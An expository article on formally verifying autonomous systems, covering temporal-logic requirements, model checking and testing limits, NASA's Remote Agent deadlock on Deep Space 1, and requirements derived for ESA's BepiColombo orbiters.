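# Verifying autonomous systems against formal requirements: why it is hard, and how far standard software engineering goes

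## What verification asks of an autonomous system

Verification of autonomous systems aims to show that machines that choose their own actions meet their requirements. These systems include driverless cars, uncrewed aircraft, spacecraft too far from Earth to steer by hand, and programs with no physical body that act on a computer network. Most verification methods come from older work on critical software, such as flight controls and railway signals. Engineers could list in advance nearly every situation that software would meet, but autonomous systems meet situations that nobody listed. Engineers disagree about how much this matters. Many think the hard part is specifying what the system must do, and that established techniques can then check whether it does so. Others think those techniques fail on autonomous systems, no matter how well the requirements are written.

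*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper from a working group of the engineering society IEEE, describes verification as the process of determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Validation determines whether the stated requirements are the ones people need. David Cook, a computer scientist who has checked simulation models for US military projects, told Muehlhauser in an interview (*David Cook on the VV&A process*) that verification checks whether engineers are building the system right, and validation checks whether they are building the right system. If the people who specify a lift forget to forbid opening the doors between floors, a lift that opens them there can pass verification but fails validation.

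The word "autonomous" also needs careful definition. Leahy and colleagues describe an autonomous system as one that people tell what to achieve and that decides how to do it, with little human intervention, in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A robot in an assembly plant may work alone and even cleverly, but they call it automated because its owners control the conditions around it so strictly that they can predict every decision it makes. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, define autonomy by function. Their autonomous agent interprets sensor data, builds a model of its surroundings, selects goals, plans actions to reach them, and keeps adding to its knowledge. A thermostat or a lift does none of this. The two accounts differ on simple machines in complex, unpredictable surroundings, which Leahy and colleagues would count as autonomous and Sifakis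 and Harel probably would not.

Unpredictable surroundings make verification harder because engineers often check requirements against a model of the system and its environment, and they cannot model situations they have not anticipated. Leahy and colleagues add another difficulty, which they call context. Designers of ordinary software settle legal and ethical questions at design time, but whether an autonomous system obeys the law depends on the decisions it makes during operation. Somebody therefore has to turn "drive lawfully" into conditions on behaviour that a tool or a tester can check.

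### A requirement in exact notation

A formal requirement, or specification, is written in a notation with exact meaning, so that a tool can check it. The two basic kinds of requirement on behaviour over time are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) explains that a finite observation can always expose a violation of a safety property but never a violation of a liveness property. For example, a robot that has not yet delivered its parcel may still deliver it later.

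A requirement's wording can mislead readers about whether it is a safety property or a liveness property. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), a survey for the US Department of Defense, gives two examples of what developers might want to prove: that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is rotating, and that the module which selects courses of action can never enter an infinite loop. The first is a safety property. The second is a liveness property, although it is worded as a prohibition, because it means that the module always finishes eventually, and no finite wait can show that a computation will never finish.

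Temporal logic is a notation for such statements. It adds to ordinary logic a few operators about time, chiefly □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"), and some versions attach time limits to the operators. Take a small rule for a mobile robot: whenever an obstacle is reported within 2 m, the robot stops within 1 s. Let *near* stand for "the sensor is reporting an obstacle within 2 m" and *stopped* for "the robot's speed is zero". The rule becomes

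$$\Box\,(\mathit{near} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 1\,\mathrm{s}}\ \mathit{stopped})$$

The formula means that whenever *near* is true, *stopped* is true at some moment within the following second. Writing the requirement this way exposes a gap in the English. A robot that keeps moving towards the obstacle in short bursts, halting for an instant at least once every second, satisfies the formula. Whoever wrote the sentence probably meant that the robot should stay put while the obstacle is there, which requires a stronger formula.

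Requirements of this form are common enough to have a name, bounded response. *Bounded Response*, a description of the pattern, gives the example of a machine that must inform its user within 11 time units of suspecting a malfunction. Without a time limit, "the robot eventually stops" is a liveness property, but Henzinger (1992) pointed out in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety. An observer with a stopwatch can catch the robot breaking the one-second rule, so a runtime monitor, a small program that watches the system in operation, can check the rule too.

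Suppose that the sensor is dead and never reports anything, so *near* is false at every moment. An implication "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Since *near* is always false, the part in brackets is true at every moment, which makes the whole formula true. The robot can therefore drive into a wall at full speed and still satisfy its requirement.

Engineers call this a vacuous pass. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2003) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in any system where nobody ever sends a request. A robot that never leaves its charging station also satisfies the obstacle rule, but for a different reason: it is always stopped. Doing nothing satisfies many safety requirements, so a specification usually needs a liveness property too, such as "the robot eventually reaches the far door".

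The obvious repair for the dead sensor is to write the rule about the obstacle and not about the report. Let *obstacle* mean that something really is within 2 m. If the sensor reports every such obstacle within, say, 0.1 s, and the robot stops within 1 s of the report, then the robot stops within 1.1 s of the obstacle's coming into range. The delays simply add. The trouble is that the repaired rule has brought in a new requirement:

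$$\Box\,(\mathit{obstacle} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 0.1\,\mathrm{s}}\ \mathit{near})$$

This was no harder to write than the original, but whether it holds depends on things like dirt on a lens, low sun and glass doors, so studying the robot's program can't settle it. Leahy and colleagues make the same point with a car that must stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. The rule involves how the car perceives the pedestrian, decides what to do and carries out the decision, and each of those needs its own kind of requirement. Checking any one of these requirements may be feasible, but combining the results into a claim about the whole car is harder.

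The repaired rule may still be the wrong rule. A robot moving at 3 m/s that waits 0.7 s before braking travels 2.1 m in that time, so it hits an obstacle 2 m ahead before its deadline has passed. A verifier would report no violation, because whether the rule itself is right is a question for validation.

### Ways of checking

In model checking, a tool exhaustively searches a model of a system for forbidden behaviour. In the procedure described in Rozier's *Specification*, an engineer supplies a model *M* of how the system works and a formula *φ* for how it should behave. The tool negates *φ* to describe every forbidden behaviour, combines the negation with *M*, and looks for a run of *M* that is forbidden. If it finds one, it prints the run as a counterexample that an engineer can replay step by step. If there is none, every run of *M* satisfies *φ*. This result applies to the real machine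 only so far as the model is faithful.

The same tool can catch the dead sensor. The engineer uses it to check □¬*near*, "the sensor never reports an obstacle", which should fail. A counterexample means that reports can occur. If the tool finds none, the earlier pass was empty. Rozier recommends several such sanity checks on formulas before anyone relies on them. One tests whether any behaviour could satisfy all the requirements together. A stricter check, called realizability, tests whether some system could satisfy them whatever its environment does. "The robot never touches a person" fails that check unless the specification also rules out people running into the robot. Checking realizability for arbitrary formulas takes a great deal of computation, though Rozier reports progress on restricted classes.

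The weakness of model checking is state explosion. A state is one complete setting of everything in the model, and each added part multiplies the number of states. A robot on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with 8 headings and 10 speeds, has 800,000 states. Adding one person who moves in the same way raises the total to 640 billion. Modern tools handle large sets of states together rather than one at a time, and engineers shrink models by leaving out detail that the property does not depend on. Both help, but a model that keeps growing will eventually have too many states to check.

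In theorem proving, an engineer states axioms about the system and derives the property from them by logical steps that a computer checks. This avoids checking states one by one, so a single proof can cover infinitely many states, just as a proof can cover all whole numbers. The work is laborious because people usually have to find the main steps of the argument. The axioms, like a model, may also be false of the real system.

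Haugh and colleagues list three limits of formal methods as they stood in 2018. The techniques worked only on projects below a certain size, they could not assure some desired properties, and any later change to the system could invalidate the proofs. The third limit affects adaptive systems most, because they change their own behaviour while in operation.

Testing is the most familiar method, and it can be done on the real machine or in simulation. One failed test is enough to show that the system violates a requirement, but a passed test is evidence about only one run. How far that evidence applies to other runs depends on how the tester chose the test.

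### Counting accident-free hours

Not every requirement describes a single run. As an example of a required level of safety, Leahy and colleagues give fewer than one accident per million hours of operation in daylight on major highways. It seems that enough driving would show whether a system meets this requirement, so it is worth calculating how much driving that would take.

Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of none in *T* hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, a tester needs a spell of driving so long that a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without an accident:

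$$e^{-T/1{,}000{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T = 1{,}000{,}000 \times \ln 20 \approx 3 \text{ million hours}$$

One car driving round the clock would need about 340 years to complete the 3 million hours, or roughly twice that if only daylight hours count. A single accident during the test raises the required total to about 4.7 million hours. Even a car twice as safe as the requirement demands has only a 22% chance of completing the 3 million hours without an accident. The calculation also assumes that the car does not change during the test. Strictly, each software update restarts the count, unless the developers can argue that the earlier hours are still evidence about the new version.

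The figures for deaths are worse. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, or tens to hundreds of years with the fleets of the time. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the news article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives RAND's result as 275 million miles without a failure, which is again three divided by the rate. Butler and Finelli at NASA had already reached the same view about life-critical software in general, with or without fault tolerance, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Sifakis and Harel mention a level of one failure per billion hours of flight for airplanes, which by the same formula would take 3 billion hours without a failure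 to demonstrate.

A fair objection is that the calculation assumes nobody knows anything about the car except its mileage. A contributor to a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the developers' existing confidence. The contributor still finds the crude calculation useful because people keep claiming great safety from far too little evidence. But if mileage only adds to prior confidence, developers also have to justify that confidence.

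In conventional engineering, according to Leahy and colleagues, engineers break a target accident rate down into reliability figures for the sensors, the actuators and the control system, chosen so that together they meet the target, and then verify each part. A requirement like the obstacle rule can come from such a breakdown. For autonomous systems, Leahy and colleagues think the method must change to cover software that interprets scenes and plans ahead, and they call for research on how to show that a breakdown is correct and complete.

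### Writing, checking, and the word "standard"

The dispute is about whether people can write requirements for an autonomous system that are both precise and right, and whether existing techniques can then show that the system meets them.

How far standard software engineering goes depends on what the term covers. In the narrow sense, it means reviews, tests, and traceability, which is the practice of linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that covers it. In the wide sense, it also includes existing analysis tools such as model checkers and theorem provers, whether or not most engineers use them.

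The two senses differ widely in practice. Cook told Muehlhauser that he had never worked on a project that made significant use of formal methods, and that none of his colleagues had used them either. He used to teach Z, a formal notation, and found it very time-consuming and unsuited to many projects. He also objected that formal methods check whether a simulation's code is correct, but not whether the simulation matches real-world data. He had heard of their use for reactor code and for a Mars lander. This is one man's experience, mostly in modelling and simulation, not a survey of defence software. Rozier, by contrast, notes that US aviation standards incorporate formal specification and verification, and that NASA's lunar orbiter LADEE used formal methods alongside inspections and measurements of test coverage. The claim that "standard techniques are enough" could therefore be true at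 NASA but false in Cook's office, even if everyone agreed on the facts, because "standard" would cover different techniques.

Rozier emphasises specification, which she calls "arguably the biggest bottleneck" for autonomous systems. Her best evidence is a pair of studies of automated air traffic control. In one, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs for a model checker, which then ran for less than 10 hours in total. In a follow-on study comparing many possible designs, people spent over 1,000 hours preparing 1,620 pairings of a model with a set of specifications. The tool then checked each pairing in about five minutes, or some 135 hours altogether. These figures show that the search was not what delayed the work. They do not isolate the effort of writing requirements, because they compare human labour with machine time and the inputs included the system models as well as the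 formulas. Rozier also reports that some critical systems at NASA never get a formal set of requirements, and that requirements documents can mix the design, the desired behaviour and legal argument within one sentence. She recognises limits to checking too, writing that exhaustive verification is out of reach for some subsystems of today's autonomous machines.

David J. Atkinson worked on spacecraft autonomy at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before turning to research on trust in machines. In Muehlhauser's interview with him, *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems*, he defends a project description's claim that the near-infinite number of possible states "voids the applicability of traditional verification and validation techniques". The claim is too strong if it rests on the number of states alone. A proof can cover infinitely many states, and the obstacle rule depends only on a report,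 a timer and a speed, whatever else the robot has in memory. The argument is stronger when a property cannot be checked separately from the rest of the system's state, as with a planner whose next move may depend on everything it has observed so far.

Atkinson also told Muehlhauser that testing and formal methods catch errors of design and implementation, which has little to do with ensuring that the system's behaviour is desirable. He responded by writing more requirements, including one that the system must disclose any disposition of its own that could harm a person's interests. He did not claim to know how to build such a system, and said that considerable work remained on how to verify requirements for autonomous systems.

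Leahy and colleagues see gaps in both the requirements and the methods for checking them. People expect a human driver or nurse to do what is "reasonable", and nobody has a good way of turning that into a set of requirements. Haugh and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in defence work, where specifications modelled on human behaviour tended to be incomplete. Leahy and colleagues also ask for new techniques for checking particular kinds of software: planners and schedulers, programs that detect anomalies and diagnose their causes, and programs that then choose a response. They want counterparts to familiar measures as well. For example, engineers can report what share of the code their tests exercised, but they have no equivalent measure of how thoroughly they have tested the internal model of the world that many autonomous systems rely on.

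Sifakis and Harel go furthest, arguing that the complexity of autonomous systems defeats traditional model-based engineering, partly because it assumes that engineers know the requirements from the start. They also hold that formal verification of the global properties of such systems "is not feasible", because many verification questions are undecidable for systems with an arbitrary number of interacting parts, even when each part has only finitely many states. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it in every case. In their example, four cars reach a four-way stop at the same time, and each correctly follows the rule by giving way, so none of them ever moves.

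For whole systems, Sifakis and Harel therefore see simulation and testing as the only realistic option, though they admit that there is no settled measure of when such testing is thorough enough. They do not accept a low accident rate per simulated mile as sufficient, because some simulated miles are more informative than others. Engineers can still prove that a single component, such as collision avoidance, works under stated conditions. (Michael Fisher, one of Leahy's co-authors, applies a similar idea to the component that makes the decisions.) Where a car relies on machine learning to recognise what is around it, Sifakis and Harel suggest "relative verification", in which engineers prove the rest of the system correct on the assumption that the learned part is right. For the robot, that means proving the one-second rule and assuming that the sensor requirement holds. Someone must still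 define what "right" means for the learned part. Sifakis and Harel expect that definition to be probabilistic, and checking it would again require counting hours.

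## NASA's Remote Agent: checking a spacecraft that plans for itself

Remote Agent, a program, controlled Deep Space 1, a NASA probe for trying out new technology, during one week in May 1999. *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth* (Muscettola, 2000) calls Remote Agent's planner the first to operate automatically in interplanetary space. At that distance of 96 million kilometers, a radio signal takes more than five minutes each way, so controllers would have needed more than ten minutes to correct a mistake. NASA engineers had checked one part of the program with a model checker and another with hundreds of automated tests.

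### What the software decided

Controllers usually send a spacecraft a list of timed commands, but they sent Remote Agent goals, which three components turned into commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the only two goals in the mission profile: spend an hour every day on determining the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

The planner chose the activities and their times. The probe had to photograph certain asteroids to determine its orbit, so the planner got the targets from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures, and added the turns to point the camera at them. The planner started from an incomplete plan, filled it in by search, and backtracked whenever a choice led to a conflict. Producing one plan took 50 to 90 minutes.

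The executive carried out the plan. It broke each activity into commands, ran several activities at once, and monitored the conditions they depended on. If an activity needed a device on and the device went off, the executive tried to switch it back on.

The third component, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. It compared the commands sent with the sensor readings that came back. When they did not match, it searched a model of the spacecraft's parts for the most likely set of failures that would explain the readings, and proposed a repair. If the repairs failed, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe idle state and sent the planner a request for a new plan that allowed for the fault. Remote Agent needed no approval from the ground for any of this, but a single command from controllers or the probe's conventional fault protection could disable it completely.

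### Two properties of the executive

In April and May 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center analysed part of the executive with SPIN, an existing model checker, to evaluate the technique. Remote Agent's official qualification for flight relied on conventional testing. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) gives the full account of the analysis. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, summarises it and also covers what happened after the flight.

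The executive was written in Lisp, which SPIN doesn't accept as input, so the group rewrote the relevant code by hand in SPIN's own modelling language. They kept only what affected one data structure, the lock table. Two tasks could require conflicting conditions, such as the camera being on and the camera being off, so each task had to lock a condition before bringing it about. A background process, the daemon, stayed idle until the lock table or the record of the spacecraft's actual state changed, and then compared the two. If a locked condition no longer held, the daemon had to interrupt the tasks that relied on it.

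The group reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model with a small number of tasks and conditions. The model did not include the planner or Livingstone. The group made most of their simplifications informally, without proving that an error in the Lisp would survive into the model, so finding no errors in the model would have been weak evidence that the real program was correct. The errors they did find were better evidence, because every one was also in the Lisp.

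Remote Agent's programmers explained the code and suggested properties to check. The group settled on two. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task relying on it must be terminated. They wrote the second in temporal logic:

$$\Box\,(\mathit{property\_broken} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{tasks\_informed})$$

This is the obstacle rule's pattern without a deadline, so a daemon that took a week to react would satisfy it. It is a liveness property, which no finite test can refute. SPIN can refute it on a finite-state model by finding a run that gets stuck or loops forever without the tasks being informed.

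The search revealed five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. Havelund and colleagues describe the first four as classical concurrency errors, meaning that they appear only when processes interleave in an order the programmer did not expect. For example, the daemon could interrupt a task that was releasing a lock, and the task would then end with the lock still held. The programmers had protected all the code except the lock release against such an interruption.

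Another of the four errors was in the daemon. Before going to sleep, the daemon checked a counter to see whether anything had changed while it was working. If a change arrived after this check but before the daemon was asleep, the counter went up too late, and the wake-up signal arrived before the daemon was waiting for it. The daemon then went to sleep and missed the fault. The group suggested putting the check and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other processes cannot interrupt.

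Each SPIN search took between half a second and 20 seconds and visited at most about 200,000 states. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and the verification about one week more. As in Rozier's air-traffic studies, the human work took far longer than the computation, but here we know that most of that work went into turning Lisp into a model SPIN could search. Writing requirements was not the bottleneck for this component, since each one fits in a sentence.

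### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday 17 May 1999. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, report that an unrelated fault on the probe had used up much of the available time, so the team skipped a planned 12-hour warm-up and went straight to a two-day run. At about seven the next morning, the team realised that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine on schedule. Its executive had stopped carrying out the plan, but the spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were working normally. The team sent low-level commands to gather information and ended the run, with about 70% of the experiment's objectives met. By late afternoon they had found the cause.

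Two tasks in the executive were supposed to take turns, each sleeping until the other signalled. Call them A and B. Each time round its loop, A checked whether B had signalled since A last looked, slept if not, and then did its work and signalled B. The failure goes like this:

1. A checks, finds no new signal from B, and is about to sleep.
2. B signals. The count of signals goes up, but A is still awake, so the signal wakes nobody.
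3. A goes to sleep, waiting for a signal that has already come.
4. B goes to sleep, waiting for A's next signal, which A can send only after waking.

Neither task can ever continue, a state called deadlock. The Ames group had found the same mistake in the daemon two years earlier. In both cases, the code checks and then sleeps, leaving a gap between the two steps. The fix, a critical section, is also the same.

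More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not produced the deadlock. Nayak and colleagues say the two tasks had raced each other thousands of times on the ground without it. By the same calculation as for accident-free driving, three thousand races without a deadlock would support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that fewer than one race in a thousand deadlocks, and only if the timing in flight resembled the timing on the ground. Testers do not control how the tasks interleave, and they had not anticipated the conditions in which this failure occurred. A model checker tries every order in which the tasks can interleave, including the rare ones that cause a deadlock.

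The Ames group asked themselves whether their tools could have caught the error. On the Friday after the failure, the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code without saying where the fault was. One half of the group read the code and picked out roughly 700 suspicious lines. The other half received those lines on Saturday afternoon, with an explanation of the data structures but no hint about the error, and by Sunday morning had a small model written in Java. Java PathFinder, a translator that the group had built after the 1997 work to reduce hand modelling, converted it for SPIN, which reported the deadlock. (They still had to get from Lisp to Java by hand.)

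This weekend is weaker evidence for model checking than it may seem. The group had no contact with the Remote Agent team while they worked, but they already knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and people in both halves of the group recognised the pattern from 1997. They found the suspected error by reading the code, then confirmed it with SPIN. A code reviewer who had read the 1997 results and looked for every unprotected check before a sleep might have found the error before launch without a model.

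In the slides *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, Pecheur, a member of the group, writes of the mistake behind the in-flight failure, "V&V found it... two years ago!" That gives verification slightly too much credit, because it had found the same mistake in different code from the code that failed in flight. According to Havelund and colleagues, the programmers wrote the failing code after the 1997 analysis was over. The group also hadn't been assigned to check the whole executive and lacked the resources to do so.

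The error had little to do with autonomy, since any program with two cooperating tasks can contain it. SPIN looks for deadlocks by default, so the error can't be blamed on a missing requirement either. For this component, the engineers who say that established techniques are enough have a good case, provided that those techniques include model checking and someone applies it to the code that flies.

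Keeping up with that code takes a lot of work, though. As the flight approached, a board of senior team members reviewed every proposed change, because each fix altered a program that had already been through several rounds of tests. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. The team wrote a patch for the deadlock within a day or so, but the Deep Space 1 project declined to send it because it had had too little testing and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. That estimate was based on experience with the ground testbeds, which had not revealed the first deadlock. But the new run would last only six hours, and the team had prepared a procedure for saving most of it if the executive froze again.

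The run on Friday 21 May met the remaining objectives, despite a second fault. A message reporting the engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so the program's estimate of that state became wrong. The error happened to be harmless. Bernard and colleagues say that repeating such messages periodically would have prevented the problem, but that the team had treated this as out of scope. No analysis of the lock table could have found this fault, because it arose from an assumption about Remote Agent's inputs, as with the robot with the dead sensor.

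### Checking plans instead of the planner

Bernard and colleagues argue that Remote Agent's autonomy "is not qualitatively different" from that of conventional fault protection, and that engineers can gain confidence in both by testing. Smith, Feather and Muscettola write in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (2000) that little of the existing practice for verifying critical systems applies to planners. Smith and Muscettola co-wrote both papers. The claims are easier to reconcile if the first is mainly about issuing commands based on a spacecraft's current state, which fault protection had long done, and the second is about the planner's search.

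A planner's output is hard to predict even for the people who built it. During the first hours of the flight, telemetry showed the planner taking a different search path from the one it had taken on the ground the day before, under conditions the team believed were identical. The plan was still correct, and the team later traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets that was not the same on the probe as on the testbed.

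According to Smith and colleagues, a planner can fail in two ways: by not finding a plan within the time limit, or by producing one that breaks a requirement. Ideally, they would have proved that the planner's model of the spacecraft rules out every plan that breaks a requirement. They thought such a proof might be possible for some requirements, but that the problem was "almost certainly undecidable in general".

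Checking one finished plan is much easier. A plan is a finite list of activities with start and end times, so a program can test any precise rule against it without knowing how the planner found it. One rule in the planner's model was that the probe must hold a steady heading whenever the engine is thrusting. In logic:

$$\forall a\,\bigl(\mathit{thrusting}(a) \rightarrow \exists b\,(\mathit{steady}(b) \wedge b \text{ contains } a)\bigr)$$

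Every period of thrusting in the plan must fall entirely within a single period of steady pointing on the same heading. For each period of thrusting, the checker searches the plan for a matching period of pointing.

The checker's rules came from two sources. Smith and colleagues automatically translated the constraints in the planner's model into logic, and checking plans against these constraints tested whether the search obeyed the model. A plan can pass that test and still be dangerous if the model is wrong, so they also wrote a small, separate set of requirements and had spacecraft engineers review the English versions. They acknowledge that this set may be incomplete and that the English may not match the logic, in which case the checker did not apply the rule the engineers approved.

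### Which plans to check

The testers described the planner's inputs with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the health of the camera and the length of a turn, and chose 2 to 10 values for each. This gives about 30 billion combinations, including impossible ones, so they used two much smaller sets of test cases. In one, every pair of values from different parameters occurred together in at least one case. In the other, each case differed from a known good input in a single parameter, which made the cause of a failure easy to identify.

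Smith and colleagues put the total at 289 cases, although the sets they list add up to 267 (126 for pairs, 119 for single values and 22 for interfaces). Bernard and colleagues count 269. Any of these totals is tiny compared with 30 billion. The pair and single-value sets together caught 74 of the 84 known defects that made the planner miss its deadline or produce an incorrect plan. Nobody knows how many unknown defects there were. Smith and colleagues say they had no objective measure of the planner's reliability and knew of no coverage measure for a planner's model.

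Some of the gaps were found before the flight. The tests assumed that a turn took at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. During integration, the team came across a defect by chance that depended on a combination of three quantities: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next session of asteroid pictures began, and how long the turn to the first asteroid lasted. Testing all pairs of values can't be relied on to find a fault that depends on three.

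Then, in March 1999, the project asked for changes that led the team to compress a six-day scenario into two days. This removed the slack between activities, and the planner began to run out of time before finding plans that existed. It was too late to redo the whole test suite, so the team concentrated on when the planner might have to restart after a fault. Two days contain 172,800 seconds, each a possible starting time. The team studied the model, picked 25 times when the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 cases at or around them. These exposed two more bugs. The results also implied that the planner would find no plan at about 0.5% of starting times, so the team prepared a contingency procedure.

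This last method was much more effective per test than the general suite because the testers used their knowledge of the model to decide what to test. They did the analysis by hand, for one scenario, after the model had stopped changing.

Testing still required human work despite the automation. A full round took nearly six work-weeks, of which running the cases and the checkers took about half a day. Half the effort went into updating and debugging the tests after the planner's inputs changed. The checker could report which requirement a plan had violated, but people had to work out why. When the planner produced no plan, they had even less information and had to read traces of the search.

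### A rule that nobody had written down

Smith and colleagues count a plan as correct if it is consistent with the accepted requirements, so the checker did not distinguish better plans from worse ones. A plan that took a needlessly long route to every asteroid would pass if it broke no rule and arrived in time. Read literally, the goal of running the engine "for at most 12 hours" is met even if the engine never starts, though in practice the navigation software supplied a thrust schedule as a further goal. This hardly mattered for a two-day demonstration, but a mission that relied on such a planner for years would need some requirement on how much useful work a plan gets done.

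The planner's model posed a larger difficulty. Engineers traditionally use flight rules, such as not taking pictures while the engine is thrusting, to check command sequences written by people. Remote Agent used such rules to generate the commands. The model was therefore a formal specification of acceptable behaviour, and the planner could be no better than the modellers' knowledge of the spacecraft. About 45% of the 233 problem reports on the planner concerned the model, compared with fewer than 10% for the search engine. Bernard and colleagues found that people had sometimes built different parts of a model on conflicting, unstated assumptions.

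The team had limited resources, so they had concentrated their formal testing on the models and tested the underlying engines only as a side effect, but the deadlock was in an engine. They concluded that validating models "alone does not suffice", and that formal methods are worth applying to the engines because many missions can reuse them.

A model could pass its tests and still lack a requirement, as happened with the camera. The six-day scenario had Remote Agent switch the camera off after use. In March 1999, two months before the flight, the Deep Space 1 project ruled this out because of concerns about the effect on temperatures. Earlier plans that switched the camera off had followed the rules of the time, so no checker could have flagged them. The team already had a simulated fault in which the camera's switch was stuck on, so they left it active for the whole two-day run. Remote Agent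 then left the camera on, as the new rule required, because it treated the switch as broken.

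## Deriving requirements for self-managing spacecraft from goals and hazards

In a project with the European Space Agency (ESA), Emil Vassev and Mike Hinchey of Lero, the Irish software research centre, developed a systematic way to look for requirements that, like the camera rule, nobody has yet written down. In their method, Autonomy Requirements Engineering (ARE), engineers take each goal of a mission, ask what could get in its way, and specify what the spacecraft should do on its own if that happens. *Autonomy Requirements Engineering* (Vassev and Hinchey, 2013) describes how they applied the method to BepiColombo, ESA's mission to Mercury.

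### From mission goals to self-* objectives

BepiColombo has two orbiters, one to survey Mercury from a low orbit and one to study its magnetic field. They travel joined, with an extra propulsion module for the cruise. The plan was for them to drop this module near Mercury and use rocket engines to enter a polar orbit, where the survey craft would separate and descend. Vassev and Hinchey call this goal "orbit placement".

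ARE starts with a goals model, a set of diagrams and notes that record each goal's purpose, targets, constraints and "actors", meaning everything that plays a part in it. The actors in orbit placement include the engines, the base on Earth, Mercury and the Sun. *Requirements Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems with ARE and KnowLang* (Vassev, 2015) explains how engineers can find unstated goals. They list current problems and negate each one, and they ask why each existing goal matters and how to achieve it.

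The obstacles to orbit placement include strong solar radiation, large temperature swings, disturbances to the trajectory and loss of contact with Earth. Engineers turn these obstacles into requirements using a generic checklist for the type of mission. Its main entries are "self-*" objectives, such as self-healing and self-protecting, which describe how the system should respond when something threatens a goal. In Vassev's cloud computing example of self-healing, if one machine fails, another must take over its applications.

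For orbit placement, Vassev and Hinchey derived seven kinds of objective in 15 variants. Self-capture, for example, means the spacecraft works out for itself how to steer into orbit around Mercury, and self-thermal-control means it keeps its equipment within the proper temperature range. A checklist that included self-thermal-control might have led someone on Deep Space 1 to ask earlier how switching off the camera would affect temperatures, though an engineer who knew the spacecraft would still have had to supply the answer.

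The rest of the checklist covers what the objectives depend on. For orbit placement, the spacecraft must know its target orbits, the gravity of Mercury and the Sun, and how much radiation each instrument can tolerate. It must monitor the radiation around it and the progress of its own operations. It also needs adaptability, which here means being able to change its trajectory when something disturbs its orbit.

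### Self-protection in formal notation

In English, the self-protection objective is to detect high solar irradiation and protect the onboard electronics and instruments, if necessary by shading them or turning them off. A variant is to use the chemical engine to move to a safe position around Mercury, if possible.

Vassev and Hinchey formalised this objective in KnowLang, a language for representing what a system knows. A KnowLang state is an expression that is either true or false, usually about a sensor reading or a completed action. The orbiter is in high irradiation when the radiation outside, *r*, is above 50. A goal is a state to reach, and for self-protection it is

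$$\neg(r > 50)\ \wedge\ \mathit{AtPolarOrbit}$$

A policy then links the goal to actions:

| Radiation | Action | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|
| below 90 | shade the instruments and turn off the electronics | none given |
| 90 or more | move the spacecraft up | 0.5 |
| 90 or more | move the spacecraft down | 0.4 |
| 90 or more | let the software choose its own actions | 0.1 |

An onboard program, the KnowLang Reasoner, applies the policy and recalculates the probabilities after every action, based on how well it worked. The orbiter would therefore be an adaptive system, and an analysis based on the initial probabilities would soon be out of date. However, Vassev explains that even when the software chooses its own actions, it picks them from a predefined set. A model checker could still ignore the probabilities, try every permitted choice, and search for one that breaks a requirement,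 such as a minimum safe altitude. The published policy includes descending as a response but sets no minimum altitude.

Vassev and Hinchey present the specification as partial and meant only to demonstrate the notation, but it shows how a requirement can change when translated from English into logic. The English objective is about the electronics and instruments, but the formal goal includes neither. Shading an instrument doesn't lower the radiation outside, so when *r* is between 50 and 90 the prescribed actions cannot achieve the goal, which becomes true only when the radiation drops by itself. An orbiter that ignored the radiation and lost all its electronics would also reach the goal, as long as it was in polar orbit when the radiation passed.

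A formula closer to the English would use the knowledge that the checklist asked for. If $d_i$ is the radiation reaching instrument *i* and $D_i$ is the most it can tolerate, the requirement is

$$\Box\,(d_i \le D_i)\quad\text{for every instrument } i$$

No spacecraft can guarantee this against a solar storm of unlimited strength, so engineers would also have to state the worst storm they are designing for.

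The other half of the goal, *AtPolarOrbit*, also has a problem. It is true when the last action the spacecraft completed was its move into polar orbit, so if moving up to escape radiation counts as an action, the escape makes it false. Vassev's cloud example contains a similar mismatch. The goal for an overloaded machine is to have transferred an application elsewhere and to no longer be overloaded, but one of the two policies for this goal mostly slows or stops the application, which doesn't transfer it.

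The BepiColombo specification also contains obvious mistakes. It counts the chemical engine as started if its last action was to stop, and as stopped if it was to start. It counts the orbiter as having arrived at Mercury only when a reading equals exactly 0.39, so if one reading is 0.40 and the next is 0.38, the policy for entering orbit never begins.

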